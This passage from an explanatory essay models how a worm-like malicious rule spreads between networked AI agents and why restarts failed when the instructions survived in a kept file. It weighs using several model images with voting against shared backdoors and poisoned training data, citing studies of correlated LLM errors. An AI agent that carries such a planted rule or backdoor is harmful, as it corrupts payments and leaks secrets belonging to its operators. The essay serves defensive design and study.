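[a + d + √((a − d)² + 4bc)] / 2 = (1.20 + √0.97) / 2 ≈ 1.092.

The product bc represents the loop from networked agents to isolated ones and back, which neither type's own figure includes.

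Matsuoka then assumes that the operator isolates messages, quarantines imported files, prevents agents from changing their startup settings and removes infected agents faster. These limits on contact and persistence lower the values to 0.35 and 0.08 in the top row and 0.10 and 0.12 in the bottom row. The spectral radius is now 0.381, so 100 infected agents lead to 43 new infections, then 17, then 6.

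Scheduled restarts can help, because each value in the table is proportional to how long an infected agent stays active. If restarts shortened that time by a tenth, the original spectral radius would fall from 1.092 to 0.983, just enough for the infection to die out. But the restart has to remove the rule, and restarting the AgentWorm agents didn't remove it, because the instructions were in a file that the restart kept.

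The calculation describes only the early stage of agent-to-agent spread, while most agents are still clean. It doesn't cover a common release, which puts the rule into every agent at once. The agents in a fleet with a spectral radius of 0.381 could still fail together if their shared model contained a backdoor.

### How many images a voting group needs

Using several models would limit how many agents one bad release affects. If the agents do separate jobs, the affected ones can still cause harm. But if several agents process the same invoice and vote on the result, the healthy agents can outvote the faulty ones, as long as at most f of the 3f + 1 agents are faulty.

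If all 3f + 1 replicas load the same bad image, they can all fail together, however often they restart. If they use m images, spread as evenly as possible, the most widely used image runs on (3f + 1)/m replicas, rounded up. With three images this is always f + 1, which is one more than the group can tolerate, while four images keep it to f or fewer.

| Fault threshold | Replicas | Images | Replicas on each image | Most that one bad image can affect | Within the threshold? |
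|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | No |
| f = 1 | 4 | 3 | 2, 1, 1 | 2 | No |
| f = 1 | 4 | 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | Yes |
| f = 2 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 7 | No |
| f = 2 | 7 | 3 | 3, 2, 2 | 3 | No |
| f = 2 | 7 | 4 | 2, 2, 2, 1 | 2 | Yes |

With four images, one bad image can corrupt as many agents as the group can tolerate, so a single break-in elsewhere would exceed the limit. A group of seven would need seven different images to tolerate both a bad image and one break-in.

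More than one image may also be bad. Suppose each of four replicas has its own image, and each image independently has a 5 per cent chance of being bad. The chance that two or more are bad is

1 − 0.95⁴ − 4 × 0.05 × 0.95³ ≈ 1.4%,

compared with 5 per cent if all four replicas share one image. Now add a 3 per cent chance of a common cause that makes every image bad, such as poisoned text in all the training sets. The total becomes

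1 − 0.97 × (1 − 0.014) ≈ 4.4%.

The common cause now accounts for most of the risk. Seven replicas with seven images would reduce the total only to about 3.4 per cent, and no number of images could bring it below 3 per cent. Restarting servers more often has a similar limit, set by the chance that their image is bad. All these percentages are invented, and the calculation counts any two bad images as a failure, even if they would respond to different triggers.

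### How replicated systems obtained different software

Castro and Liskov's file server ran the same program on all four replicas, so one bug could affect them all. *BASE*, a 2001 paper by Rodrigues, Castro and Liskov, described a version in which each replica ran a different operating system (Linux, Solaris, OpenBSD or FreeBSD) with its own file-system code.

Different systems can give different correct answers to the same request. They may list a folder's files in a different order, identify a file by a different number, or record a slightly different time. A vote would count these differences as faults, so Rodrigues and colleagues specified exactly what a user should see and put a layer of software called a wrapper around each system to produce it. The wrapper sorts the lists, substitutes common file numbers, and uses a time that one replica proposes and the others check. A recovering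 replica compares this common view of its files with the other replicas' views, because the raw data on their disks would not match.

The replicas still share the specification, the voting software and the wrapper's design, so a mistake in any of these can affect every replica. The mixed group took 4 per cent longer on a software-development benchmark than OpenBSD alone, the slowest of the four systems, and 391 per cent longer than Linux alone. Linux was faster partly because it replied before it had safely stored the data, which broke the file-sharing standard.

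Few services have four separately written versions, so another method is to generate variants of one program automatically. Platania, Obenshain and colleagues did this in *Towards a Practical Survivable Intrusion Tolerant Replication System* with Prime, a program that keeps replicas in agreement. Each time a replica restarts, it loads a clean operating system, a partly compiled copy of Prime and a special compiler from a read-only disc. The compiler uses a new random number to rearrange the program's memory and replace some instructions with equivalent ones.

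Pucella and Schneider point out in *Independence From Obfuscation* that attacks typically depend on such details. An attack that works on one replica will therefore probably fail on the next, and an attacker needs f + 1 different attacks. What the attacker learned about a replica before its restart is also less useful afterwards. In *Proactive obfuscation*, Roeder and Schneider (2010) used the same approach in a firewall and a storage service and found that it added little to the overhead of running the replicas.

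Every variant does what the original program does, and the operating system, the partly compiled program and the compiler are the same on every disc, so a backdoor in the program's logic would survive each recompilation. Platania and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't help if the protocol itself has a flaw. They calculate that a group of seven replicas with a terabyte of data, restarting one replica a day, could have a 95 per cent chance of surviving 30 years even if each replica had only a 54 per cent chance of lasting a year without a break-in. That assumes replicas fail independently, which would not be true if the shared parts had a fault.

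Randomised recompilation has no good equivalent for model weights. Quantizing a model may leave a backdoor in place, and retraining from scratch on the same poisoned data would probably recreate the backdoor, as Hu and colleagues' repeated runs suggest. A fleet would need models with separate origins, much as BASE used separately written operating systems.

### How often different models make the same mistakes

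Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made the same errors more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

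Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted this kind of overlap into a number of independent votes. If k models' errors have an average correlation of r, the group is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent votes. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. Their average correlation was 0.391, so they were worth 2.18 votes, and adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. *SynthAVE* (2026) found much the same in a product-labelling task, where 21 combinations of models and prompts were worth about 2.6 votes.

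Even these correlations can understate how often a whole group fails. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 problems (5.2 per cent), about 2.5 times as many as the correlations between pairs of models predicted. Chen attributes the excess to a common cause that pairwise figures can't capture, much like the extra 3 per cent in the four-image example. However, the ratio is based on only 17 problems, and its plausible range is 1.7 to 3.4. The models may also have given different wrong answers, which would split a vote rather than win it.

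Choosing models from different families helps, but not by much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used 15 open models' internal activity to estimate whether each model accepted a claim as true. The chance that two models both accept a false claim is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' individual error rates. If each accepts 20 per cent of false claims, both accept 4 per cent when their errors are independent, 8.2 per cent when r is 0.26, and 9.8 per cent when r is 0.36. Those two correlations are the averages that Gorbett and colleagues found across families and within them. The measured rates of shared error were even closer, at 8.9 and 9.8 per cent. With another way of reading the internal activity, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same one.

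The overlap can be greater in specialised work. On questions about Colombian law, models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

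Shared training text is one likely source of common errors, since many developers use Common Crawl. Another is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's output, which can pass on traits as well as mistakes. Models may also share base weights, as Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5 do. In a larger comparison of 349 models, Kim and colleagues found that agreement in error was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 8 points higher for models with the same base architecture. Customers can't always see such links. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.87 per cent of the cases where both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

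These studies measure ordinary mistakes, so they can't be used to estimate the probability that two models share a backdoor. Two models may fail on the same question just because it is hard. If one supplier's employee planted a backdoor, it would affect only that supplier's models and those derived from them, even if other companies' models made similar ordinary mistakes. But poisoned web text could put the same backdoor into two models that otherwise make different mistakes. An operator who runs four brands of model shouldn't assume that they are four independent images.

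### What diversity costs

Agents built on different models will often disagree even when none of them is faulty. If four healthy invoice agents each independently make the usual decision 95 per cent of the time, at least one will depart from it on about 185 of every 1,000 invoices. A firm that treats each disagreement as a sign of compromise will spend most of its time investigating healthy agents, but if it ignores cases where only one agent disagrees, it may miss the first sign of an attack.

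A wrapper like the one in BASE can remove only some of these differences. The firm could have the agents vote on a few fixed items, such as whether to pay, how much and to which account. But the firm has no simple way to compare four differently worded emails to a supplier, and two honest agents may judge a borderline invoice differently.

The voting rule affects how much diversity helps. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found only modest diversity among models from 20 providers. Choosing the most diverse groups of models removed about one in ten wrong answers under majority voting, but those groups reached a decision less often under rules that required near-unanimity.

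Weaker models can also outvote a better one. In one of Kohli's tests, the nine-model panel was right 77.7 per cent of the time and its best member 84.2 per cent. On Colombian law, a vote among 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. An operator might accept lower accuracy for protection against a bad image, but would also have to audit and update every model separately.

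Using more images also makes it more likely that at least one is bad. If each image independently has a 5 per cent chance of being bad, the chance that at least one of four is bad is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single shared image. Even if voting stops one bad agent from approving a payment, that agent can still leak the bank details on the invoice, because all four agents have to read the invoice. Preventing the leak requires a separate control, such as Matsuoka's recommendation that no agent should have unrestricted access to both secrets and the outside world.
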